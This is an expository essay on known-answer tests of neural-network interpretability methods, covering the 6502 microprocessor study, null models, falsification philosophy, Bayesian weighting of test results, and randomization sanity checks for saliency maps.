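# Known-answer tests of interpretability methods: what failing and passing them shows

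## What a known-answer test of an interpretability method is

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts on examples until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, and those steps can't be read directly from the weights. An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns a claim about how it produces its outputs. Researchers can check whether to believe such claims with a known-answer test, in which they apply the method to a system whose workings they already know and compare the method's claim with those workings.

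Four kinds of claim come up most often in these tests. The first is about which inputs affected a network's output. A saliency map, for example, is an image that marks how much each input pixel supposedly mattered to the output, often based on how sharply the output would change if that pixel changed a little. The second is about which components carry out a task. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the network, replacing an internal activation (a number that a component produces while the network runs) with another value and observing how the output changes.

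A third kind of claim is about what the network represents. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and many researchers model it as a direction in the space of the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each of its learned units, or latents, corresponds to one feature. The last kind of claim is a written description of what a single unit responds to, such as "names of months". A language model now usually writes this description from passages that activated the unit.

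### Why a plausible answer is weak evidence

If a saliency map highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat, nobody can check by eye whether the network relied on them, although anyone can check that the photograph shows a cat. Checking the map would require understanding the network's weights, which is the problem the map was meant to help with. Descriptions of units are no easier to check. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, none of them comes with a correct description to compare against. Researchers therefore rely on substitute scores, which can disagree about the same description. Explanation methods also disagree with one another, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) responds by constructing cases in images, tables and time series for which the right explanation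 is known in advance.

Without such cases, a reader has to judge an explanation mostly by how it looks. A map that highlights the ears looks right whether the network uses the ears or the method merely traces outlines, because ears have conspicuous outlines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, complain that researchers take more care to show that their explanations are understandable than that they are faithful to the network, which rewards persuasive explanations.

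In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and too often failed to check that a method reflects real properties of the network and that the examples shown are typical. They repeat an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a unit in an image network responds to random static. A common technique generates the single image that should activate the unit most, and here it may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like static. If each pixel varies independently around gray on a bell curve, plain gray is the most probable single image, yet for an image of 100 by 100 pixels practically every sample lies about √10,000 = 100 standard deviations away from it. The gray square is a correct result for the technique, but it misleads anyone who assumes it looks like the images the unit usually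 responds to.

Quantitative evidence alone does not show that an interpretation is correct. Morcos and Leavitt give the example of a unit in a text network that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative in tone. The finding attracted wide attention, but when other researchers later disabled the unit, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

Their remedy is to state hypotheses that could turn out false. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is compatible with any result. A much better version predicts that disabling neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a direction spread over many neurons should do more damage than removing single neurons. Six years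 later, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) graded four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and found that none met all three standards.

Morcos and Leavitt add that researchers must be able to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the system under study. This is hard on an ordinary network, because when both are in doubt, either could be responsible for an odd result. A known-answer test removes doubt about the system in advance by trying the method on a testbed, which is a system with a known answer. The ground truth is the answer that the testbed's makers believe is correct, and they score the method against it. If the makers are wrong, a miss is evidence against their answer rather than against the method.

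### A microprocessor under the tools of neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a known-answer test of their own field's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the wiring. The resulting diagram of 3,510 transistors was accurate enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record the state of every transistor. The games stood in for animal behaviors, though nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the chips that handle joystick input.

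Computer science students learn the right answer in their courses. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on other modules, such as the registers, which hold a byte each, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds. That unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard analyses would lead anyone toward this description.

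The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections. Some of the types matched real roles, such as holding a state or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not indicate how the parts compute anything together.

Jonas and Kording next ran a lesion study. They disabled transistors one at a time, by forcing the input high, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for exactly one. (The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) By the usual reasoning of lesion studies, those 186 would include "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion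 grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game.

Recordings of activity worked no better. The paper counted a "spike" whenever a transistor switched from off to on and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning to brightness, but the five displayed were all known to have no direct relation to it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated while groups of 64 were far from independent, as in neural tissue, although the interactions in the chip are very simple.

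Two analyses got part of the answer. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the instruction decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where results of arithmetic go. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it found a link between two parts of the decoder that the paper describes as spurious. The other analysis, a factorization, described the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six time courses. One closely followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both of which are real and important signals. But the number six was chosen by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and the clock was recognized only by comparing the components with a list of 25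 signals whose purpose was already known.

None of this amounted to an account of instructions, registers and adders, and Jonas and Kording therefore judged that the methods fell well short. They gave no numerical score, so the verdict depends on their view of what it means to understand a processor, and a more generous reader could count Granger causality as a partial success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the study to support a call for formal definitions of what such work should achieve. The design of the experiments was also partly at fault. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned far more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which code was running. The data are a less likely cause, since *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists published methods for extracting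 functional modules from a chip's wiring diagram, although those methods start from the knowledge that the chip is made of logic gates, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a brain.

The obvious objection is that a chip is not a brain, and Jonas and Kording concede much of this. Neurons are analog, slow and massively parallel, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a small design team working for a few years. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small and deterministic, it has few modules, and the experimenter can manipulate any part of it. That seems right about size and noise, but it is less convincing for methods that rely on something brains have and the chip lacks. Tuning curves, for example, make more sense if the cells of a region share a function.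 Jonas and Kording allow that brain areas may be more modular in this way than the chip is, though they suspect that this appearance is partly an illusion.

Interpretability researchers use similar analyses. They disable components one by one, plot a unit's activity against some property of the input, and break activations down into a few directions. The results on the 6502 are a good reason to be suspicious of these methods, but they don't show how the methods perform on neural networks. Researchers need a different kind of testbed to find that out.

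### Where the ground truth comes from

Testbeds differ most in how their makers come to know the answer, because that determines what a test can check.

The simplest way to know the answer is to use a system that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. Researchers run a method on this kind of system, called a null model, to see what the method finds anyway. In 2009, neuroscientists ran a similar test on a dead salmon. They put it in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and obtained a significant response from a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model, BERT, with random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier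 trained on those activations predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the weak correlations. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a randomized network.

Any claim about learned computation in a null model is false by construction. The activations can still carry information about the input, because different words produce different activations even under random weights, and a classifier can exploit those differences. Redrawing all the weights removes everything the network learned, while redrawing one block removes only what that block learned. With B randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is below 0.05 with 20 copies. A null model cannot be used to test whether a method detects learned computation when it is present.

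Researchers can create a known-answer test by writing a function by hand and passing it to the method in place of a network. Take f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ − x₂. The output doesn't depend on x₃, so a method that gives x₃ any importance is wrong. Before scoring the method, the test's maker still has to decide what "importance" means. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the two terms are 3 and −3, so the inputs contribute equally in size, but a small change in x₁ moves the output three times as far as the same change in x₂. A bare function also lacks a network's internals, so it can test claims about which inputs matter or what a unit responds to, but not claims about circuits.

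Researchers can build the answer into a network by setting the weights by hand or translating a program into weights. They then know what each component does as well as how the whole network behaves. The 6502 microprocessor is a testbed of the same type, although it is a chip rather than a network. Building the system gives the strongest available guarantee about its mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that the result resembles what training produces. A method may fail because of a peculiarity that no trained network shares, or do well because the design is unusually tidy.

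Training a network to follow a known rule restores some realism. Researchers pick a rule, generate examples that obey it, and train a network until it follows the rule. In *Pando* (2026) the rule is a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions that leads to an answer, so the researchers know the correct output for each input. This tells them how the network behaves, to the extent that it has learned the rule, but not how it computes its outputs. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks with identical behavior can compute it in very different ways. A method that finds a circuit unlike the decision tree may therefore have described the network correctly.

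## Why a failure can count for more than a pass

An interpretability method is sound for a class of networks if the claims it returns about those networks are correct. Real methods are often partly right, but the all-or-nothing version makes the logic of a known-answer test easier to follow. When a method fails such a test, researchers can argue as follows:

1. If the method is sound for systems like the testbed, and the auxiliary assumptions hold, the method gives the right answer on the testbed.
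2. The method gave a wrong answer.
3. So the method is unsound, or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

An auxiliary assumption is anything besides the method's soundness that has to hold for the predicted result to follow. The ground truth has to be correct, and if the researchers trained the testbed to follow a rule, it has to have learned that rule. They also have to run the method without bugs and with suitable settings, and their score has to measure agreement with the ground truth. The argument is valid, so accepting the first two lines means accepting the third. But the third line says only that the method is unsound or an auxiliary assumption is false. Researchers can conclude that the method is unsound only if they have separate grounds for trusting every assumption.

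A pass, by contrast, does not prove that a method is sound, because unsound methods can pass too. If "importance" means the effect of a small change in an input, the correct ranking for the earlier function f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ − x₂ is x₁, x₂, x₃. A procedure that ignores the function and always ranks the inputs in the order they are listed would give this ranking. It would fail on 3x₃ − x₂, but a researcher who tried only the first function would not find out.

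*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives a less artificial example. Suppose a network translates English into Spanish, one of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form, and in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. "This neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" then fit every training example equally well, but only the first reading suggests that the network infers gender from profession. Both readings would pass a test made of sentences like those in the training data, even though at least one of them is wrong.

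### Who or what is to blame

The idea that failures count for more than passes goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Scientists deduce predictions from a theory and check them. A failed prediction falsifies the theory, while a successful one gives them no reason to discard it, though a later test may still overturn it.

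Popper wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", since a defender can always say that the experiment was unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates his logic, in which one genuine counterexample refutes a theory, from his advice to working scientists, in which a single conflicting observation is never enough. Popper wanted a reproducible effect before he would call a theory falsified. Likewise, failing a known-answer test on one trained network is weaker evidence against a method than a failure that recurs when other people retrain the testbed and run the method again.

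The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained why it is hard to tell which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his main example, an experiment by Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the experiment indicated the opposite. Many physicists took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem replied that the prediction depended on several assumptions, including some about how a medium acts on the particles, and that the experiment showed only that at least one of them was wrong. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to.

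Duhem meant this as a point about physics, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. If I believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street and then see none, I can give up the belief, or I can decide that I am on a different street, wrong about what brick looks like, or hallucinating. Larry Laudan objected that this describes what people could do, and that nobody has shown that all the options are equally reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply to Quine too quick, since he held that standards of reasonableness are themselves among the beliefs open to revision. But people who argue about a failed interpretability test usually share those standards and disagree about one or two specific assumptions, so Laudan's point seems good enough for such disputes.

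Two cases from astronomy show that blaming an assumption for a failed prediction can be right or wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

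Both excuses were respectable because they gave astronomers somewhere to look. Popper's rule is that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable, and he called the other kind ad hoc. The same rule applies to testbeds. Suppose that a method fails and its defenders reply that the testbed's training data were too narrow. This predicts that the method will succeed on a testbed with broader data, which somebody can check. If they reply that "toy networks are different from real ones", that predicts nothing until they say which difference matters. Popper was also strict about definitions. If a method assigns importance to the unused input x₃ and its defenders then say they meant something else by "importance", they have made a new claim, which needs its own test.

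Unlike the astronomers, who couldn't remove Neptune and observe Uranus again, interpretability researchers can change one assumption behind a testbed, rebuild it and repeat the test. This helps them find testbed artifacts, which are results caused by a peculiarity of the testbed, its answer key or its scoring rather than by the method. A failure is decisive if no auxiliary assumption can reasonably explain it. Duhem's argument means that researchers can't be logically certain a failure is decisive, but they can have very good evidence that it is.

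Researchers may keep using an interpretability method after a decisive failure if they have nothing better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's argument, against Popper, that scientists keep a theory that makes false predictions until they have a better one. Keeping the method can be sensible, but it does not make the method any sounder.

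### What exactly has failed

A failed test refutes only claims that imply the method would pass. One genuine counterexample refutes the claim that a method gives correct answers on any network of a given class. If the claim is instead that the method is useful on large language models, a failure on a three-input function or a tiny transformer contradicts it only if the claim also covers such systems, or if some further argument connects them to large language models.

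This settles most of the dispute about whether a method must pass a given test, because people who disagree about it often have different claims in mind. If a claim covers the testbed and the auxiliary assumptions hold, the method must pass for the claim to be true. A claim that leaves the testbed out can be true even if the method fails. Passing doesn't guarantee that a claim is true if it goes beyond the tested systems.

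*Much Easier Said Than Done* examines linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to read out some property of the input. Researchers had used probes to pick out the units that respond most selectively, on the theory that the network relies on them most. When the paper's experiments removed groups of units from four image networks, the units that probes identified were only weakly related to the units whose removal did damage. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the damage better. This result counts heavily against the claim that probes find the units a network depends on, but it does not refute the claim that probes can decode information from a network. The paper suggests that probes are somewhat effective because the units they identify overlap with the units whose removal does damage.

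A single counterexample cannot refute a claim about an average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats many interpretability results as claims of this kind. To check whether certain components cause a behavior, researchers sample inputs and interventions, compute a score for each, and estimate the mean score over the whole population. If the claim is that the mean is at least 0.9, then 99 scores of 0.95 and one score of zero still average 0.94, so the claim stands. Researchers also tend to change their test inputs as results come in, often to look for counterexamples, and this can invalidate ordinary error bars. To address this, the paper uses a type of interval that stays valid under such changes. Similarly, a failure that refutes the claim that a method is correct on all networks of a class may not refute the claim that it is correct on most of them.

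Other claims are about people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: those that mathematics can refute, such as that a model has a certain symmetry; those that need a benchmark; and those that say a person can predict what a model will do on new inputs. Testing the last kind requires a study with users. A method could score badly against a testbed's ground truth and still help people predict what a network will do, although it would then be unclear why it helped.

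Researchers can be tempted to choose the scope of a claim after seeing the result, so that a method "for transformers" that fails on a small transformer becomes a method "for large transformers". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that questions such as "Is this the honesty feature?" have no definite target, and that researchers should say which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they have in mind, and under what conditions the conclusion transfers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper credits this practice with three of its most useful results. In one of them, attribution patching, a fast approximation to interventions, was negatively correlated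 with the measured effects of those interventions near the end of training.

*Position* (2026) includes falsifiability in a checklist for interpretability papers, along with a precise definition of the goal and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* explains in more detail what falsifiability requires. For a claim that a certain feature causes a certain error, the feature has to be a stable unit, interventions on it have to have predictable effects, and researchers have to say in advance what would count as failure. Many current claims don't meet these criteria, since the same intervention can affect several behaviors at once, or can work on one input and fail on a similar one. But the paper calls falsifiability and reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on an interpretation. This is clearly right about falsifiability,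 since even a claim that researchers have already refuted is falsifiable.

The case against requiring falsifiability everywhere is that a lot of good science isn't testing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Hacking observed that scientists regularly run experiments with little bearing on any current theory. An interpretability researcher who browses a network's units for ideas is doing something similar. Morcos and Leavitt, who strongly favor falsifiability, accept that an interpretability method may suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test instead of testing one itself. Failing a known-answer test matters little for a method used only in this way, but the method also can't provide evidence for the ideas it suggests.

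### "If it fails on the easy case, it will fail on the hard one"

Researchers want to understand large networks but mostly build small testbeds. To connect the two, they often argue that a method that fails on an easy case will also fail on a hard one. The case for InterpBench, a collection of transformers built to run known algorithms, draws on this argument. The argument assumes that the testbed is easier than the target network, and that any method that succeeds on a hard case also succeeds on an easier one. If both assumptions are true, a method that fails on the testbed will also fail on the target, so researchers can predict the failure without knowing the right answer for the target.

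A testbed can be easier than the target in some respects and harder in others. A three-input function has fewer parts than a language model, and researchers can try it on as many inputs as they like, but it may lack something the method uses. The 6502 microprocessor, for example, perhaps lacked the grouping by function that suits tuning curves. The argument works only if the testbed is at least as easy as the target in every respect that matters to the method.

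Morcos and Leavitt use a bell-curve example to warn that intuitions from simple cases can fail in complicated ones. The example can also be turned into an exact counterexample in which an assumption fails in the simple case and holds in the complicated one. Suppose a procedure assumes that all data points lie at about the same distance from the center of the data. If each point is a single number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, the standard deviation of the distances is about 76% of their average, and the assumption is badly wrong. If each point consists of 10,000 such numbers, drawn independently, the figure falls to about 0.7%, and the assumption is almost exactly true. The one-dimensional case is therefore much harder for this procedure, even though it is easier to draw, compute and think about.

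Interpretability methods that pool information from many units or many examples could benefit from size in a similar way. Researchers can test whether a particular method does by making the testbed gradually more like the target. If the method improves as the testbed grows, its failure on the smallest version is only weak evidence about large networks. If it doesn't improve or gets worse, the easy-case argument becomes more convincing, although the trend could still reverse at a size nobody has tried.

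What a failure shows about larger systems also depends on why the method failed. The procedure that ranks inputs by their place in the list fails on 3x₃ − x₂ because it doesn't use the function at all. It wouldn't use a network with a trillion weights either, so the same flaw applies there, whichever system is easier. A method that fails because the testbed offered too few examples may work on a larger system that supplies more. Many other failures can't be fully explained. For these, the easy-case argument is a reason to be less confident in the method on large networks, but it doesn't prove that the method fails there.

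### How far to change one's mind

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from Richard Jeffrey, who argued that conclusive falsification is as hard to get as conclusive verification, and that it is better to ask how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In a known-answer test, the strength of that support depends on the probability s that a sound method passes and the probability u that an unsound method passes.

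Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, centers her account of evidence on rates like these. Her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) requires, at minimum, that a test had some real chance of exposing a flaw. If a procedure was practically guaranteed to agree with a claim, she calls its agreement "bad evidence, no test". Her example is a model from Duke University that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. Over 100 people signed up for its clinical trials. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept those that the model fitted best. When outside researchers kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

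For data to support a claim, *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) requires that they agree with the claim and that they would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. For a failure to count against a claim, the claim must be one that would very probably have survived the test if it were true. In a known-answer test, then, a pass is good evidence when u is low, and a failure is good evidence when s is high. A testbed can have either property without the other.

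Bayes' rule turns the two rates into probabilities. If p is the probability that the method is sound before the test, then

P(sound | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

P(sound | failure) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − u)).

Suppose p = 0.5, sound methods pass 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass 60% of the time because the test is fairly easy. A pass raises the probability that a method is sound to 0.61 (0.475/0.775), and a failure lowers it to 0.11 (0.025/0.225). The table compares this with two other testbeds. The rates are invented for illustration.

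| Testbed | Sound methods pass (s) | Unsound methods pass (u) | Probability of soundness after a pass | Probability of soundness after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, few artifacts | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Easy, many artifacts | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Hard to pass by luck, many artifacts | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.24 |

In the second row, artifacts make 30% of sound methods fail. A failure is then weak evidence, because sound methods fail almost as often as unsound ones. This illustrates Duhem's point, since the less researchers trust their auxiliary assumptions, the lower s becomes and the less they can learn about the method from a failure. In the third row, artifacts are just as common, but only 5% of unsound methods pass, so a pass is strong evidence and changes the probability more than a failure does.

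If a sound method passes with probability s and an unsound one with a lower probability u, a pass multiplies the odds that the method is sound by s/u, and a failure divides them by (1 − u)/(1 − s). The failure has the larger effect when (1 − u)/(1 − s) is greater than s/u. Multiplying out gives u − u² > s − s², or (s − u)(s + u) > s − u. Since s is greater than u, this reduces to s + u > 1.

Failures count for more than passes when the pass rates of sound and unsound methods average above one half or, roughly, when the test is easy to pass. Many testbeds are easy to pass because their makers keep the system small and clean so that a sound method will succeed. This also gives an unsound method a good chance of finding the right answer by luck. The greater weight of a failure is therefore a fact about typical testbeds, unlike Popper's asymmetry for universal laws, which follows from logic.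 *Pando*, whose testbeds are models trained to follow a decision tree, treats its negative results as more reliable than its positive ones. Whether that is right depends on how often sound and unsound methods pass on those models.

Several passes can make up for a failure if they are independent. With the rates in the first row, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.58 and a failure divides them by 8, so it takes five passes to outweigh one failure. But unsound methods often pass for the same reason each time. A saliency method that only traces outlines will do well on every image testbed where the right answer has a conspicuous outline, and five of those passes may give little more evidence than one.

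Mayo herself is wary of this sort of calculation, partly because it can compare a hypothesis with too few alternatives. A single white swan rules out "all swans are black", and so by comparison gives overwhelming support to "90% of swans are white", even though one swan barely tests that claim. Setting u by considering only methods that guess at random would be a similar mistake, because outline tracers and list-order rankers are also unsound and may pass far more often.

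She also complains that the usual Bayesian comparison ignores how researchers obtained the data. The rates s and u can account for this, but only if they describe everything the researchers did. Suppose a team tries its method with 20 different settings on the testbed in the third row and reports the best result. If each setting of an unsound method has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. A sound method, with a 70% chance each time, is almost certain to pass. After the reported pass, the probability that the method is sound is 0.61 instead of 0.93, because trying 20 settings makes an unsound method much more likely to pass.

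## Saliency maps on networks with random weights

Testing a saliency method on a null model takes little work. Researchers compute the map for a trained image classifier, replace the classifier's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of this test for several popular methods. Some produced almost the same map both times, although the randomized network could no longer recognize anything.

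### How the methods compute a map

An image classifier takes an image x, made up of pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes a score for each class it knows. Let S(x) be the score for the class that the map should explain, such as "cat". The simplest saliency method is the gradient, which gives pixel i the value

∂S/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. Software computes it by backpropagation, which works backward from the score through one layer at a time.

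A gradient only describes small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline image x′, often plain black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

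(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of zero, x now gets the value 1. In general the values add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Gradient times input is a simpler related method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. SmoothGrad makes the map less speckled by averaging the maps E for N noisy copies of the image, (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ), where gₙ is the random noise added to copy n.

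Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most of these networks use units called ReLUs, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient R back through a ReLU if t was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation also replaces it with zero if R is negative:

R passed back = R if t > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because it gave sharper pictures, and they noted that the result is not a true gradient.

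GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids Aᵏ. It averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, computes max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse, so Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, also multiplied it pixel by pixel with a Guided Backpropagation map to get Guided GradCAM. They had already noticed that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph of both animals.

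### Why the map should change with the weights

Adebayo and colleagues use the function f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to explain what they expect from a saliency method. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the explanation. For the earlier function 3x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 3), the gradient is (3, −1), and gradient times input is (3, −3). If the weights change to (−2, 1), the gradient becomes (−2, 1) and gradient times input becomes (−2, 3). The first input now lowers the output instead of raising it. A method that gives the same explanation for both sets of weights does not reflect this change.

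Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero agrees with gradient times input here, because the gradient is the same everywhere on the line. (The formula in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives half this value. That looks like a slip, since the halves would not add up to the output, but it doesn't affect the argument.)

Sundararajan and colleagues had given up on testing saliency methods empirically because every test they could think of failed to distinguish errors of the method from errors of the network. The randomization test avoids part of this problem because researchers don't need to know the correct map for either network, only that the two maps should differ.

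### Three ways to randomize a network

In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues started with a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random ones, and computed the maps. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

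The third test randomizes the training labels instead, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. The researchers trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could only do this by memorizing them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if a method gives the same explanation after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

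The largest network was Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection and was randomized in 17 steps. Two smaller networks, one convolutional and one with three fully connected layers, were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected one 98.7%. Only these two smaller networks were used in the test with shuffled labels.

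To compare two maps, the team used four measures of similarity:

- the Spearman rank correlation of the pixel values, which checks whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order
- the same correlation after dropping the minus signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of a map.

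To check that unrelated pictures score low, the researchers compared real saliency maps with random noise. Over 50 ImageNet images, the average similarity was below 0.005 on every measure for each of the three methods they tried.

### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed substantially in all the tests. Adebayo and colleagues also count GradCAM as passing, but on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed, so whether GradCAM passes depends on the similarity measure.

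Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the test. The paper reports that their maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, no matter how much of the network the team randomized. One network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

Part of this result came from a bug in the original code. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps when they repeated the experiment, and confirmed that the bug had kept the maps of both methods identical when the early layers were randomized. With their own code, Guided Backpropagation's maps still did not depend on the later layers. This is enough to fail the test, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts, and a map that does not depend on it can't explain why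 the network predicted "cat" rather than "dog". But the claim that nothing in the network affects Guided Backpropagation's maps was too strong. Even in the original experiments, they changed visibly after the network was trained on shuffled labels, although they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. After several steps of randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues traced the remaining similarity to the multiplication by the input. They multiplied the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the products still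 looked alike.

An image with three pixels, of values 0, 0.1 and 1, shows how this happens. Multiplying the pixels by gradients of 2, −1 and 1 gives 0, −0.1 and 1, while gradients of −1, 2 and −0.5 give 0, 0.2 and −0.5. Ranked by absolute value, the pixels are in the same order both times, and the black pixel gets zero whatever its gradient. But the second pixel has changed from evidence against the class to evidence for it, and the third has done the reverse.

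*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the sign and size of an attribution their meaning, since the values have to add up to the change in the score. The numbers that Integrated Gradients returns therefore did respond to the weights, but the common practice of dropping their signs and looking at the picture failed the test.

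### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared some of the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. It also highlighted parts of the image that a person would expect to matter for the class.

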